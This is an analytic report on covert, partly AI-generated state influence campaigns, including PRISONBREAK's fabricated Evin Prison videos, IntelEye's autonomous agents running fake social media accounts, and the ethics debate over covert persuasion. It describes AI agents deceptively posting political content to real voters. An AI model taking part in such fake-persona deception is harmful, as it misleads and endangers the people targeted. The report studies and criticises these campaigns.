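On 13 June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's military and nuclear sites, starting what became known as the Twelve-Day War. On 23 June, the day before the ceasefire, Israeli aircraft bombed Evin Prison in Tehran, where Iran holds many of its political prisoners. Iranian authorities said 80 people died. During the bombing, an X account in the name of a Persian-speaking woman posted an AI-generated video of an explosion at the prison gate. News organisations in several countries ran it as real.

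In *We Say You Want a Revolution*, Fittarelli, Deibert and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, traced the video to a network of more than 50 fake X profiles that they named PRISONBREAK. Darren Linvill of Clemson University had found the first 37 accounts, which posted at the same hours, used the same uncommon desktop version of X and repeated identical strings of hashtags. Nearly all the accounts were created in 2023 but posted almost nothing until January 2025. About half had registered with email addresses from one obscure provider. More than half hid the face in their profile picture, and many of the pictures also appeared on Pinterest.

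The order of events on 23 June is the heart of the case:

| Tehran time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:17 | Strikes on the prison begin, according to Human Rights Watch |
| 11:52 | A PRISONBREAK account posts about an explosion there |
| 12:05 | Another posts the fabricated video of the gate |
| 12:06 | The first genuine video of the aftermath that the researchers found appears on X |
| 12:09 | A separate account, TelAviv_Tehran, posts an AI-generated video of the prison burning |
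| 12:18 | Strikes end |
| 12:36 | PRISONBREAK accounts begin telling people to go to the prison and free the inmates |

Some of those last posts added that the area was safe. A second video, posted within an hour of the final strike, mixed generated scenes with apparently real footage of guards abusing prisoners, and its editing looked professional. Apart from that video, the posts calling people to the prison drew almost no response from real users. Iranian security forces swarmed the site that afternoon, so anyone who had believed the posts and gone there would have been in direct danger, whoever was behind the accounts.

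The prison episode was part of a longer effort to start an uprising. On 15 June, two days into the war, the accounts told Iranians to withdraw their cash and showed crowds outside banks, in footage where at least one person's body is visibly distorted. They posted a screenshot of a supposed BBC Persian article about officials fleeing the country, but the BBC confirmed that no such article had existed. They encouraged people to shout "Death to Khamenei" from their balconies at eight each evening, a form of protest Iranians had used before, and claimed to have filmed the chanting in their own neighbourhoods. The operators had taken at least one of those clips from Voice of America's Persian service and cropped it.

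The most reckless item may be a music video from August 2025, because it attributed a call to overthrow the Iranian state to three singers whom that state could arrest immediately. It showed Mehdi Yarrahi, Toomaj Salehi and Shervin Hajipour, all well known, performing Hajipour's protest song "Baraye" with new words that called for revolution. All three live in Iran and have been in prison there, and a court sentenced Salehi to death in 2024 before another overturned the sentence. The video got very few views, and the software that generated it drew Salehi's neck tattoo twice in one shot and left it out of another.

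Fittarelli and colleagues judged it most consistent with the evidence that an Israeli government agency, or a contractor working closely under its supervision, ran PRISONBREAK. They rated the likelihood of that explanation as high, of an American agency as medium-high and of any other government as low, but stressed that they could not attribute the network conclusively. These ratings are best read as a ranking, because the first two explanations cannot both be more likely than not.

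The argument depends mostly on timing. The researchers think it highly unlikely that anyone without advance knowledge of Israel's plans could have prepared and posted the material so fast, though they grant that a professional group could conceivably have done it. The first post came 35 minutes after the first strike and the fabricated video 48 minutes after it. A commercial video generator could already produce a short clip in minutes by June 2025, so the video alone is weaker proof of foreknowledge than it first appears. The second, edited video is harder to explain without foreknowledge, and so is the pattern of the network's posts, from the flurry of unrest videos on the morning the war began to the build-up of calls to protest just before the prison strike.

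Other signs point towards Israel rather than the United States. The accounts were active during office hours in Israel's time zone, though Iran's is only half an hour off. They promoted TelAviv_Tehran, which openly used an AI-generated newsreader and urged friendship between Israelis and Iranians. Of 83 accounts that reshared one of TelAviv_Tehran's posts, 70 looked like accounts that sell engagement, and all 70 had also shared PRISONBREAK's posts. Israel's foreign minister, Gideon Sa'ar, reposted the fabricated video, but that is weak evidence because journalists also took it for genuine.

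X could probably determine who ran the accounts. Its records of internet addresses and browsers were used to trace the Pentagon's accounts to Tampa, and it should hold the same kind of data on this network. Citizen Lab sent X the list of accounts on 30 September 2025 and had received no answer when it published in early October, with the network still posting. Israel's embassy in Washington did not immediately respond to CyberScoop's questions for *Researchers say Israeli government likely behind AI-generated disinfo campaign in Iran* (2025).

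### The accounts for Reza Pahlavi

At about the same time, the Israeli newspapers Haaretz and TheMarker described a second Persian-language campaign, which promoted Reza Pahlavi, the exiled son of the last Shah, as Iran's future ruler. Sources with direct knowledge of the project told the newspapers that it ran from Israel, with money from a private body that receives Israeli government support. Native Persian speakers ran fake accounts on X and Instagram and used AI tools to draft the messages, according to Dawn's *Israel funded campaigns pushing for return of monarchy in Iran* (2025). One AI-generated video showed Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu, Pahlavi and the Israeli minister Gila Gamliel walking through a "Free Tehran".

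Gamliel had hosted Pahlavi in Israel in 2023, when she was intelligence minister. Some people on the project said they felt pressure to promote her as well. If so, a campaign meant to change politics in Iran was also used to help an Israeli politician.

The evidence connects this campaign to PRISONBREAK only loosely, though press coverage has tended to treat them as one. L'Orient Today's *Israel reportedly funded campaign to restore Tehran's monarchy* (2025), for example, describes a single network. Some PRISONBREAK accounts did use the hashtag #KingRezaPahlavi and share his speeches. But reporting on the Pahlavi campaign relies on people who worked on it, while the attribution of PRISONBREAK is inferred from the accounts' behaviour. The link to the state also differs, because the Pahlavi accounts had a private funder with government support, which is not the same as a ministry giving orders.

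Raz Zimmt, an Iran specialist at the Institute for National Security Studies in Tel Aviv, said that promoting Pahlavi was a mistake because it strengthened Ali Khamenei's claim that Israel and America wanted to make Iran a monarchy and a client state again. Once it was known that foreign operators had amplified and faked chanting from balconies, the Iranian government also had a better excuse to dismiss all of it, including the chants of Iranians who meant them.

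### IntelEye's thousand agents

In September 2026 The New York Times reported that groups in China, Iran and Israel had used AI agents to run thousands of fake accounts (summarized in The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse*, 2026). The agents opened accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok by themselves, posted false political material and coordinated their posts. US officials said this was one of the first times that agents built on Chinese models had handled every stage of a campaign. American intelligence agencies and outside experts traced the Chinese and Iranian campaigns to state-backed groups, and the Israeli ones to two private firms.

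One of the firms was IntelEye, a Tel Aviv company whose founders had worked at NSO Group, the maker of the Pegasus spyware. The Times found that IntelEye had used DeepSeek, a Chinese model that anyone can download, to run roughly 1,000 fake accounts, which posted both for and against Netanyahu ahead of Israel's elections.

IntelEye denies that this was an influence campaign. Its co-founder Maor Sellek said the company does not run any and was testing how people could misuse poorly protected models so that it could get better at detecting them. He confirmed that it had bought 10,000 social media accounts, of which only about 1,000 worked, and handed them to autonomous agents. The agents commented on posts to raise engagement, but he said they were not very good at it.

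No public evidence so far shows a government sponsor. Without one, the case falls outside the definition of a covert influence campaign by a state, but it is included here for what it shows about method. Posting on both sides of an argument fits Sellek's account better than it fits work for a paying political client. That doesn't make the test harmless, because the comments went to real Israelis before an election without their consent.

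The choice of model also affects how easily a campaign is exposed. Stoic wrote its posts using OpenAI's service, so OpenAI had a record of the work and could cut off its access. A firm that runs a downloaded model on its own machines leaves no such record with the developer, so investigators have to rely on social media companies or on someone talking.

### French and Russian trolls in central Africa

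France's campaign was exposed during an online fight with Russian operators. On 15 December 2020 Facebook announced that it had removed three networks aimed at Africa and the Middle East. Two originated in Russia, and Facebook connected them to people linked with the Internet Research Agency, the St Petersburg "troll factory", or with its backer, Yevgeny Prigozhin. The third originated in France and consisted of 84 Facebook accounts, six pages, nine groups and 14 Instagram accounts. Facebook said it had found links to people associated with the French military.

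The French accounts mainly targeted the Central African Republic and Mali, where France had troops or long-standing military ties and Russia was gaining ground. They posed as local people, praised the French army and accused Russia of meddling in the Central African election due on 27 December. The Russian accounts backed the Central African government and attacked French policy. *More-Troll Kombat*, a report by Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory, found that the two sides argued, sent each other friend requests and called each other fake. Facebook said it had never before seen two foreign operations engage each other directly like this.

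Some of the French accounts presented themselves as opponents of fake news. They were often right about the Russians, but their own identities were fake. A reader in Bangui who discovered both networks would have had good reason to distrust the next warning about Russian trolls, even an honest one.

The French armed forces ministry said it was studying the findings and could not yet assign responsibility. It did not deny outright that French soldiers were involved. No French officer is known to have faced discipline or charges. The following year the military published a doctrine for influence work online.

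### The Indian army and Kashmir's journalists

The Indian campaign differs from most of the others because its audience included people under the sponsor's own government. In September 2023 The Washington Post reported that Facebook's investigators had found hundreds of fake accounts that praised the Indian army's conduct in Kashmir and accused local journalists of separatism and sedition. They traced the accounts to the Chinar Corps, the army formation based in the Kashmir Valley. Police in the region have jailed reporters under anti-terrorism law, so such accusations can put journalists at risk of imprisonment as well as damage their reputations.

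Facebook's investigators in the United States wanted to take the network down. Executives in the Delhi office objected that this would antagonise a government over territory it controlled, and they feared that Indian authorities might prosecute local staff for treason. The dispute lasted about a year, and the accounts kept posting until senior executives at headquarters ordered their removal, but the public learned the full story only from the newspaper.

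In 2022 Twitter gave the Stanford Internet Observatory data on more than a thousand accounts it had suspended, and named India as the presumptive country of origin. The operators of many accounts claimed to be proud Kashmiris. Two accounts were dedicated to singling out people the operators regarded as traitors. The Stanford researchers did not name a sponsor, but they noted that the content closely matched the Chinar Corps's own messages.

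In 2020 the Pentagon had to ask Facebook to leave its accounts up, but the Indian army did not, because Facebook's staff, according to the Post, were afraid of what the Indian government might do. A platform's rules protect people least when the government breaking them can arrest the platform's employees. No inquiry, dismissal or prosecution is publicly known to have followed in India.

### South Korea's spies and the 2012 election

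On 11 December 2012, eight days before a presidential election, officials of South Korea's main opposition party went with police to a flat in southern Seoul. They had a tip that an officer of the National Intelligence Service (NIS), the country's spy agency, was posting political comments there. She refused to open the door, and the stand-off lasted about two days in front of television cameras. On the night of 16 December, just after the last televised debate, the police announced that they had found no evidence of such comments on her computers. Park Geun-hye, the conservative candidate, won three days later by about a million votes.

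The announcement was wrong. Over the following months, journalists and investigators established that the officer belonged to an NIS psychological warfare team that posted on web forums and Twitter, praising the conservative government and disparaging its opponents. Prosecutors eventually counted more than 1.2 million tweets, many of them copies. The agency said it had been countering North Korean propaganda, which does exist, but the posts also attacked South Korean politicians by name.

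Prosecutors charged Won Sei-hoon, who had led the NIS from 2009 to 2013, in June 2013. In 2014 a court convicted him of breaking the law against political activity by the NIS, but not the election law, and gave him a suspended sentence. An appeal court convicted him on both counts in 2015 and jailed him for three years. The Supreme Court then sent the case back because it doubted that files from an agent's email account were admissible. The Seoul High Court sentenced him to four years in prison in August 2017, and the Supreme Court upheld the sentence in April 2018. Two of his senior subordinates received suspended sentences. Kim Yong-pan, the Seoul police chief at the time of the false announcement, was also tried but acquitted.

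The investigation met obstacles while Park, the winner of the election, was in office. Yoon Suk-yeol, the prosecutor who led it, was removed from the team in October 2013 after clashing with his superiors over arresting NIS officers. The full extent of the operation emerged only after Park's removal from office in 2017, when a reform committee inside the NIS reported that the agency had also organised up to 30 teams of civilians, some 3,500 people, to post on its behalf. Courts also convicted a former defence minister, Kim Kwan-jin, over political comments by the military's cyber command.

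Around the start of 2014, parliament amended the law to explicitly cover political meddling online and raised the penalties. In 2020 it passed an act that narrowed the agency's role in domestic intelligence and took away its power to investigate security crimes, which moved to the police in January 2024. Later convictions for misusing agency funds lengthened the time Won had to serve. Yoon, who became president in 2022, cut what remained of it and pardoned Kim Kwan-jin in 2024.

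### Which officials paid a price

South Korea is the only one of these countries where senior officials are known to have received criminal sentences for covert persuasion. After the American vaccine campaign, commanders lost some of their freedom to act without involving diplomats, but no officer is publicly known to have been punished. Stoic lost its accounts on two companies' services, while the ministry that allegedly hired it faced no visible consequences.

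South Korea differed from the other cases because the posts broke a specific criminal law, the victims were voters, and a strong opposition party could take up their complaint. Foreign audiences lack these protections. Filipinos cannot vote out an American defence secretary, and Iranians have no standing in an Israeli court. Targeting people at home is not enough by itself to bring consequences, as the Indian case shows. Kashmir had no elected regional government between 2018 and 2024, so the people the accounts smeared had few politicians with the power to press their case. This explanation rests on a handful of countries, and a lucky tip about a flat in Seoul may have mattered as much as any institution.

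| Campaign and alleged sponsor | Target | Use of AI | Who exposed it | Official response | Legal consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stoic, 2023–24; Israel's Diaspora Ministry | US lawmakers, Americans, Canadians | Text, personas, faces | DFRLab, OpenAI, Meta, FakeReporter, New York Times | Denial | None known; Meta sent a cease-and-desist letter |
| PRISONBREAK, 2025; most likely Israel | Iranians | Video, images, altered song | Clemson University, Citizen Lab | No public answer known | None known |
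| Pahlavi accounts, reported 2025; private body with Israeli state support | Iranians | Messages, video | Haaretz, TheMarker | No public answer known | None known |
| IntelEye, reported 2026; no state sponsor shown | Israelis | Agents running accounts | New York Times | Company says it was research | None known |
| French network, to 2020; people linked to the military | Central African Republic, Mali | Not central | Facebook, Graphika, Stanford | Could not assign responsibility | None known |
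| Kashmir accounts, reported 2023; Indian army corps | Kashmiris, including journalists | None reported | Facebook staff, Washington Post | No public admission known | None known |
| NIS posts, 2009–12; South Korean intelligence | South Korean voters | None | Opposition party, press, prosecutors | Denial, then an internal inquiry | Prison for the director; two rounds of reform |
| Vaccine posts, 2020–21; US military | Filipinos, Central Asia, Middle East | Not central | Reuters | Admission of "missteps" | None known |

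## Three positions: renounce, restrict or compete

Few of the governments linked to these campaigns have argued for them in public. Most denied involvement or declined to comment. The Pentagon went further than most in June 2024, after the vaccine campaign was exposed. According to Military.com's *Pentagon Stands by Secret Anti-Vaccination Disinformation Campaign in Philippines After Reuters Report* (2024), its spokeswoman Lisa Lawrence did not deny the story. She said that the department ran such operations "to counter adversary malign influence" and that its process was "deliberate, methodical, and comprehensive". The department's own review had already criticised its control of its contractors. Fuller arguments come from officials who fought over these campaigns in private, and from philosophers and policy analysts.

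Some hold that a democracy should persuade foreigners only in its own name. Others would allow secrecy in narrow circumstances, with rules on aims, content, targets and approval. A third group wants democracies to match the scale and speed of their rivals. Few people hold any of these views in pure form, and several who seem to belong to one camp support proposals from another.

### Speaking only in one's own name

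In *How Democracies Can Win an Information Contest Without Undercutting Their Values*, Jessica Brandt (2021), then at the Brookings Institution, proposes that democracies should not secretly influence public debate, either by spreading false or misleading information or by deceptive practices such as invented personas. She wrote after Facebook had caught French and Russian trolls arguing with each other in central Africa. The French accounts were often right about the Russians, but they would still have broken Brandt's rule because it also bars deceptive practices.

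One of her reasons is that self-government depends on citizens believing that they can find out what is true and act on it. A government that plants manipulated content weakens that belief and its own authority. People who learn that their government deceived foreigners may stop trusting what it tells them at home, and foreigners may think less of democracy.

Her other main reason is strategic. Authoritarian governments control much of what their own people read, do not care about commercial damage to Western platforms, and face almost no political consequences for lying. They therefore have less to lose from deception, and a democracy that responds with its own lets them choose the terms of the contest.

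Brandt proposes that democracies run sustained campaigns of truthful messages about corruption and repression in rival states, fund independent media, sanction assets that Russian officials and their associates hold in Western banks, and carry out cyber operations. She cites a US Cyber Command operation that reportedly knocked Russia's Internet Research Agency offline around the 2018 midterm elections. She accepts secret and even hostile action against a propaganda office but rejects deceiving the public. She thinks France should have exposed the Russian accounts and helped African governments resist them, and she notes that the French foreign ministry had itself warned against "the temptation of counter-propaganda". Laura Rosenberger and Lindsay Gorman made a similar case in *The Washington Quarterly*, treating the contest as one over platforms and laws as well as messages.

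Much of Brandt's argument is about blowback, and that part applies only to campaigns that are exposed. If a campaign stays secret, she is left with her claim that manipulated content corrupts debate. That claim is a strong objection to the posts about pork in Chinese vaccines, but a much weaker one to a fake Iranian student who shares accurate Amnesty International reports.

RAND's *Planning Ethical Influence Operations*, a study for the US military, reports that ethicists who write about influence see its threat to autonomy as the main moral problem. On this view, a woman in Tehran who reads the fake student's post gives it weight because she thinks the writer shares her situation and has no obvious reason to mislead her. She would weigh the same words differently if she knew that a foreign military command had written them, which is why the sponsor hides its name. The sponsor takes away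 a judgement that was hers to make and treats her as an object to be moved, even if every word is accurate and nobody ever finds out. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant similarly held that a policy affecting other people's rights is unjust if it can succeed only while its author keeps it secret.

By that test, taken literally, camouflage, ambushes and undercover police work are also wrong. Someone who wants to renounce covert persuasion but keep camouflage has to explain the difference. The natural explanation is that enemy soldiers, unlike civilians, have lost any right to honesty about where the next attack will come from. This is reasonable, but it implies that people can lose the right not to be deceived, which raises the question of who else might have lost it.

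Two American diplomats who opposed the vaccine campaign sounded like Brandt, though neither is on record as wanting to end such work everywhere. "We're stooping lower than the Chinese and we should not be doing that," one told Reuters, as TimesLIVE reported. That objection applies even if the campaign is never exposed. The other asked whether the operation was worth the risk to a fragile alliance, a concern that does depend on exposure. Both were objecting to one operation, in one country, during a pandemic, and defending the embassies' old power to block such operations. Greg Treverton, a former chair of the US National Intelligence Council, said that the campaign "crosses a line", which suggests that he thinks other campaigns would not.

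The critics in Scientific American divide in the same way. Kate Starbird, who studies disinformation at the University of Washington, objects to all such operations, arguing that they damage "the values and trust that sustain democracies". The economist Charles Kenny wants to ban intelligence operations from public health, which would still allow them on other subjects. Timothy Caulfield of the University of Alberta said that the government had knowingly spread misinformation "that killed people". He may be right, but Reuters could not establish that the campaign caused deaths. The case against it does not depend on proving that, because commanders who spread doubt about the main vaccine available to a country in a pandemic were taking a grave risk with other people's lives.

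### Secrecy with limits

Secrecy is easiest to justify in war. In April 2026, while American forces were trying to rescue an airman stranded in Iran, the CIA planted a false story that rescuers had already found him and were taking him out of the country by road. Uren (2026), in *American Diplomats to Fight Propaganda … on X*, approves of the operation because it had a definite military purpose, stayed within the area of the rescue, and could hardly, he thought, have harmed civilians. Andrew Lohn, a former National Security Council official, said in The Intercept's *Pentagon Document* (2025) that he would not worry much if foreign soldiers wrongly expected a raid on a Wednesday from the east when it was coming on a Tuesday from the west.

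The law of war allows ruses, such as decoys and false information about troop movements, but forbids perfidy, which means abusing the enemy's trust in a legal protection. For example, it is perfidy to email enemy officers an invitation to meet a Red Cross representative and then ambush them. Neither rule offers much guidance on secretly persuading civilians in peacetime, which most of the exposed campaigns set out to do.

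Cécile Fabre, a political philosopher at Oxford, has made the most careful argument that deceiving or obstructing civilians can be right. *The Case for Foreign Electoral Subversion* (Fabre 2018) argues that a state may use non-violent means to interfere in another country's democratic election to prevent or end large-scale violations of human rights.

1. All people have human rights, and they hold them against everyone else and every government, including foreign ones.
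2. Democratic rights are conditional on this. People have them only to the extent that using them makes it more likely that they will respect the human rights of others, including distant strangers. Nobody has a right to authorise mass violations.
3. Voters who use their votes to enable such violations forfeit the right to do so, and an outsider who stops them does not wrong them. Fabre compares this with self-defence: an attacker who wrongfully threatens your life loses his right not to be killed, and you don't wrong him by killing him.
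4. Some elections fit this description. Suppose Jones, the president of a country called Blue, has invaded a neighbour's eastern province and will continue if he wins again, while his opponent, Smith, would negotiate.
5. The neighbour may therefore work for Jones's defeat, in proportion to the threat. It may run propaganda aimed at Blue's voters, pay for Smith's campaign, and in principle even tamper with the vote.

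Fabre extends the argument to governments that abuse their own people. Her example is Serbia in 2000, when Slobodan Milošević was under indictment for crimes against humanity and his security forces were repressing a growing majority that wanted him gone. The United States helped the opposition with polling and campaign research. Fabre thinks the argument can also cover a candidate who has so far only promised to commit violations. If a man announces that he will attack Albert as soon as he can find a baseball bat, and Bob offers him one, Bob has no complaint against anyone who stops him.

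Fabre considers three objections. The first is that some voters may have been misled, like the many Americans who voted for Lyndon Johnson in 1964 because he promised "no wider war" in Vietnam while his officials prepared for one. She replies that if such voters would have rejected the candidate had they known, they ought to welcome the interference, and if they would have supported him anyway, they have forfeited their right against it. The second is that the candidate may be bluffing to please his party's hawks. She replies that if a man shoots at you with a gun that, unknown to both of you, holds only blanks, you may still shoot back. The third is that people may vote for Jones despite his war because he would help the poor. She grants that interference may infringe these voters' rights, but thinks that protecting third parties can justify it, since otherwise no war that harmed innocent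 people could be just.

Fabre calls her conclusion pro tanto, meaning that it gives a real reason in favour that other reasons may outweigh. She warns that disinformation and tampering could create so much distrust that they undermine democracy itself, which could be worse than sanctions or even "a very quick war".

Her reply about misled voters is too quick. A voter may be glad that Jones lost and still object that a foreign government decided the result, just as a patient may be glad of an operation and object that nobody asked for consent. The reply about blanks is more dangerous, because it lets a state act on a reasonable but mistaken belief, and the interfering state itself judges whether the belief is reasonable. The American government was sure enough about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction in 2003 to go to war over them, and there were none. Other governments can also claim that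 their suspicions are reasonable. Alexander Leveringhaus's *Beyond Military Humanitarian Intervention* (2021) considers Fabre's argument alongside a defence of assassinating tyrants and examines how new technology affects such proposals.

Even someone who accepts every step of Fabre's argument would find little in it to excuse the exposed campaigns. It permits outsiders to obstruct people who are doing wrong or are about to, but not to lie to the people they are meant to be helping. The Filipinos who read the vaccine posts were not enabling anybody's crimes, and neither were the Kashmiri journalists or the Black members of Congress whom fake accounts lobbied. The argument comes closest to excusing the campaign aimed at Iranians, because their government does commit grave abuses against its own people. But the PRISONBREAK accounts deceived the victims of those abuses and urged them towards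 a prison that had just been bombed.

In *Government Use Of Deepfakes*, a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, Byman, Linna and Subrahmanian (2024) focus on procedure rather than justification. Deepfakes are images, recordings or videos fabricated with AI. The three put five scenarios to six people with experience in intelligence, the military, industry and policy research, including two retired generals and a former White House lawyer. In one scenario, Western agencies consider faking a video of a dictator who is planning genocide, in the hope of bringing him down. In another, a drug company fills its own computers with plausible but useless designs to mislead thieves.

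All six were uneasy about governments using deepfakes and opposed using them on a government's own population. All but one were enthusiastic about the false drug designs, which hurt only people who steal them. One retired general would accept a fabricated video in an emergency if it showed a real event that nobody could safely film. Another doubted that anyone could confine a deepfake to its intended audience.

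From these interviews Byman and colleagues drew seven questions for officials to answer before any deepfake goes out:

- Will it work, and could something honest work instead?
- Who will see it?
- Could it harm innocent people?
- Is it legal?
- Whom does it portray?
- What is it for?
- Can anyone trace it back?

The answers would go to a White House committee with members from the defence, justice, state and treasury departments and the intelligence agencies, as well as a security-cleared member from civil society. At first, the president would have to approve each use. Byman and colleagues start from a presumption against deepfakes and expect exceptions to be rare. Under a companion approach by RAND, planners would judge whether an influence effort is necessary, effective and proportionate. They would do an initial screening and a full assessment of the ethical risks, then write a statement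 justifying the effort.

Questions like these would have helped in 2020, even though the campaign against Chinese vaccines used fake people and few if any deepfakes. It targeted a whole public and put civilians at risk, its operators concealed their role poorly, and sharing vaccines was an honest alternative. The diplomats raised several of these points at the time, but the commanders were free to ignore them, so such questions help only if the people asking them have the power to act on the answers.

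Most of the six thought a deepfake could be acceptable as an answer to a rival's. One supported a "no-first-use policy" and said that a government responding should "flood the internet". But Russia and China use deception constantly, so a government could invoke this exception on almost any day. The officers behind the vaccine campaign also thought they were retaliating. An exception for retaliation needs a limit on what the retaliation may contain, or it removes most of the restriction.

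The same three scholars came closer to a workable limit in *Should Democratic Governments Use Deepfakes?* (2024), where they argue that a government deepfake will usually become public. Fact-checkers may catch it, better software may detect it years later, or an agency proud of its work may leak the story. This is a forecast, but officials who took it seriously would approve only what they could defend afterwards. The vaccine campaign fails that test, but the CIA's story about the airman passes, since Politico reported it within days and Uren held it up as a model.

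Censorship and danger to local speakers are harder cases. Someone who reads an American website in a police state may get into trouble if the site says it is American, and a local reporter may need a false name to stay alive. A government can deal with much of this without hiding its involvement. It can give a writer a pseudonym while naming itself as the publisher, and it can smuggle signed material past a censor. The United States has openly funded Radio Free Europe since the 1970s, including its broadcasts to countries that tried to keep it out. That leaves cases where the sponsor's name alone would endanger the audience, and supporters of limited secrecy would strengthen their argument by showing how often these occur.

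### Matching the rivals

Advocates of competing point to what rivals are doing now. William Marcellino, a behavioural scientist at RAND, told The Intercept in 2025 that Russia and China were already running influence campaigns at scale with AI and that groups linked to the Chinese state had designed systems for "public opinion warfare". Countering them, he said, "likely requires AI at-scale responses". In 2020 General Richard Clarke, then head of US Special Operations Command, said that the military would need AI to understand how adversaries and populations think.

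RAND's *Acquiring Generative Artificial Intelligence for U.S. Department of Defense Influence Activities* (2025), based on expert interviews and a workshop, argues that the American military needs generative AI both to defend against foreign influence campaigns and to mount its own "where appropriate". It cites Doppelgänger, a Russian campaign that cloned the websites of real news organisations, and Spamouflage, a Chinese group linked to nearly 5,000 fake accounts that posed as American voters. The report criticises the lack of a department-wide plan for using the technology, which it describes as "a tool, not the answer" because it multiplies skills that influence staff already have.

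The argument also rests on speed. Three former Pentagon officials told Reuters that before 2019, the need for embassy approval often stopped commanders from replying quickly to Chinese messages. A rumour can cross a country in an afternoon, while a request to Washington may take weeks, and a correction does little once people have made up their minds. General Braga, who pushed for the vaccine campaign, had long wanted to use propaganda more in peacetime competition. Congress partly agreed with officers like him, and a 2019 law explicitly authorised clandestine military influence operations outside war zones.

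The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a hawkish research institute in Washington, has tried to show what the United States loses by holding back. Max Lesser and Kellie McSween published FDD's *Rubio Instructs State Department To Actively Combat Adversarial Information Warfare* (2026) a few days after a leaked cable showed Secretary of State Marco Rubio telling embassies to push back against anti-American propaganda. Their main example is Niger. Russian campaigns there stirred up anti-American feeling from at least 2020, and after a coup in 2023 a civil society group created by Russia's foreign ministry handed out Russian flags at protests. Niger then ended its military agreement with Washington, and the United States lost a base that had cost $280 million. Lesser and McSween also cite forged Chinese documents about supposed American biological weapons laboratories in Taiwan, and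 Chinese efforts to weaken the alliance between the United States and the Philippines.

The case for covert competition holds only if rivals run large campaigns, those campaigns change what happens, an open reply would be too weak, and a secret reply would do better with drawbacks worth accepting. Advocates have good evidence for the first claim but offer much less for the others.

Lesser and McSween say, cautiously, that Russian influence "helped create the conditions" for Niger's break with the United States, and soldiers who had taken power by force made the decision. The loss of the base does not show how much the propaganda contributed, still less whether American messages of any kind would have saved it. The size of a rival's operation is not evidence of its effect either. Emerson Brooking of the Atlantic Council, a former Pentagon adviser, told The Intercept in August 2025 that Russia's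 automated campaigns were "not very good" and that AI "tends to make these campaigns stupider". Models have improved a great deal since, but those who want to copy rivals' campaigns still have to show that the campaigns work.

The argument from speed also fits the vaccine campaign badly, because nearly all the accounts appeared months after the Chinese claims about the origin of Covid that had provoked the campaign. Most of the posts, including pictures of pigs and syringes, did not answer those claims. A senior officer involved said of the campaign's aim, "We were looking at how we could drag China through the mud." Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, objects to the language of countering. She argues that defensive and offensive uses of these tools are the same, so a military that acquires them to answer its adversaries can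 use them exactly as its adversaries do.

Some of the most energetic advocates of competing want to do it openly. In the Washington Examiner's *How America can fight back against enemy propaganda* (2026), Lesser and his FDD colleague Ivana Stradner urge American diplomats to go on the offensive under their own names, for instance by publicising how the Russian army extorts money from its wounded soldiers. Their model is French Response, an account that the French foreign ministry opened on X to rebut false claims with sarcasm and internet humour. It can reply within minutes because nobody has to build a persona first. France was caught running fake accounts in 2020 and now also competes openly, which is close to what Brandt recommended.

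A state can refuse to deceive and still compete openly for influence, but the United States has chosen to give up much of its open work. Congress ended funding for the State Department's counter-propaganda centre in 2024, Rubio closed the office that succeeded it in April 2025, and the Trump administration has cut money for Voice of America, Radio Free Asia and Radio Free Europe. Stradner and Lesser call the attempt to shut the broadcasters self-defeating, and Uren describes the overall policy as "leading with your chin". A government that cuts its own open messaging can't fairly cite the resulting gap as a reason to use fake accounts.

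The remaining case for covert competition is narrower and more serious. Some audiences may dismiss anything an American official says, however true or quick, yet listen to someone who seems to be one of their own. The Rubio cable moves towards this approach by asking embassies to recruit local influencers and academics. The method is overt if those people say openly who supports them, but otherwise it resembles the CIA's arrangement with the student leaders of the 1950s. Lesser and McSween warn that messages that people perceive as manipulative can backfire on the United States.

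Nearly everyone on this side accepts limits in principle. The Information Professionals Association (2025), which represents people who do this work, wants operations "unleashed" but with "appropriate oversight and legal and ethical boundaries". Special Operations Command says people will supervise its AI tools. Supporters of restriction would agree with both statements, but the two sides would disagree about whether an ambassador should be able to say no to a campaign and whether the officer who wants it should also judge it.

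### Five questions of fact

If someone holds that deceiving a civilian is always wrong, no evidence about a campaign's results would change that judgement. Everyone else, including Brandt in most of her argument, relies on claims about how the world works. The three positions differ on five of these claims.

1. Do covert campaigns change what people think or do, and does AI make them better at it? What matters is the comparison with the same message under the sponsor's own name. If a signed message does nearly as well, there is little left to compete for in secret, and few operations would pass the first test that Byman and colleagues set.

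2. What does exposure cost a democracy? Brandt expects a lasting loss of trust at home and abroad, and Byman and colleagues fear that a government caught lying may lose credibility for years or even decades. Advocates of competing treat the embarrassment as bearable. The answer may also depend on who pays, because the people harmed by the discovery of a campaign are often not the ones who ran it.

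3. Can a government keep secret campaigns under control? The case for restriction depends on this more than on anything else. If approval rules give way whenever commanders feel pressed, then restriction will in practice look much like competition, with more paperwork.

4. Can anyone write rules for AI persuasion tools that work? The safeguards described so far assume that an official can look at a proposed message and decide. An AI system that writes a different reply to each of a hundred thousand people does not produce anything a committee could read in advance, so the rules would have to govern something else, such as the system's instructions, its targets or its records.

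5. Would rivals answer restraint with restraint? If they would, a public promise to renounce fake personas could buy something valuable. Brandt herself doubts that it would be simple, because Russia and China would have to believe that sanctions and cyber operations would end if they stopped. If rivals would not respond at all, the case for renouncing has to rest on what deception does to the democracy that practises it and to the people it deceives.

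## Do these campaigns persuade anyone, and does AI change that?

A campaign's reach is the number of people who were shown its posts, whether or not they read them. Engagement is what people do in response, such as liking, sharing or replying, which they can do without changing their minds. Changed opinion is the difference between what people think after seeing a message and what they would have thought without it. It is the hardest of the three to measure because it requires a comparison group. Outsiders have figures for the reach and engagement of several exposed campaigns, but nobody has published a measurement of how many minds any of them changed.

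### Views, likes and replies

The American military's fake accounts got little engagement. In *Unheard Voice*, Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory calculated that the average tweet got 0.49 likes and 0.02 retweets. Facebook posts aimed at Central Asia often had fewer than ten likes. Only 19 per cent of the covert accounts and pages had more than 1,000 followers, and some of those followers were probably fake. The Central Asian pages each gained up to several thousand followers in their first weeks, then lost followers in the summer of 2021, possibly because Facebook was deleting the fake accounts that followed them.

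Two videos did reach hundreds of thousands of viewers on Facebook. One covered Kyrgyzstan's reported ban on Russian war symbols, which suited the campaign's purpose. The other was a television clip about an Uzbek farmer growing apricots and watermelons in the desert.

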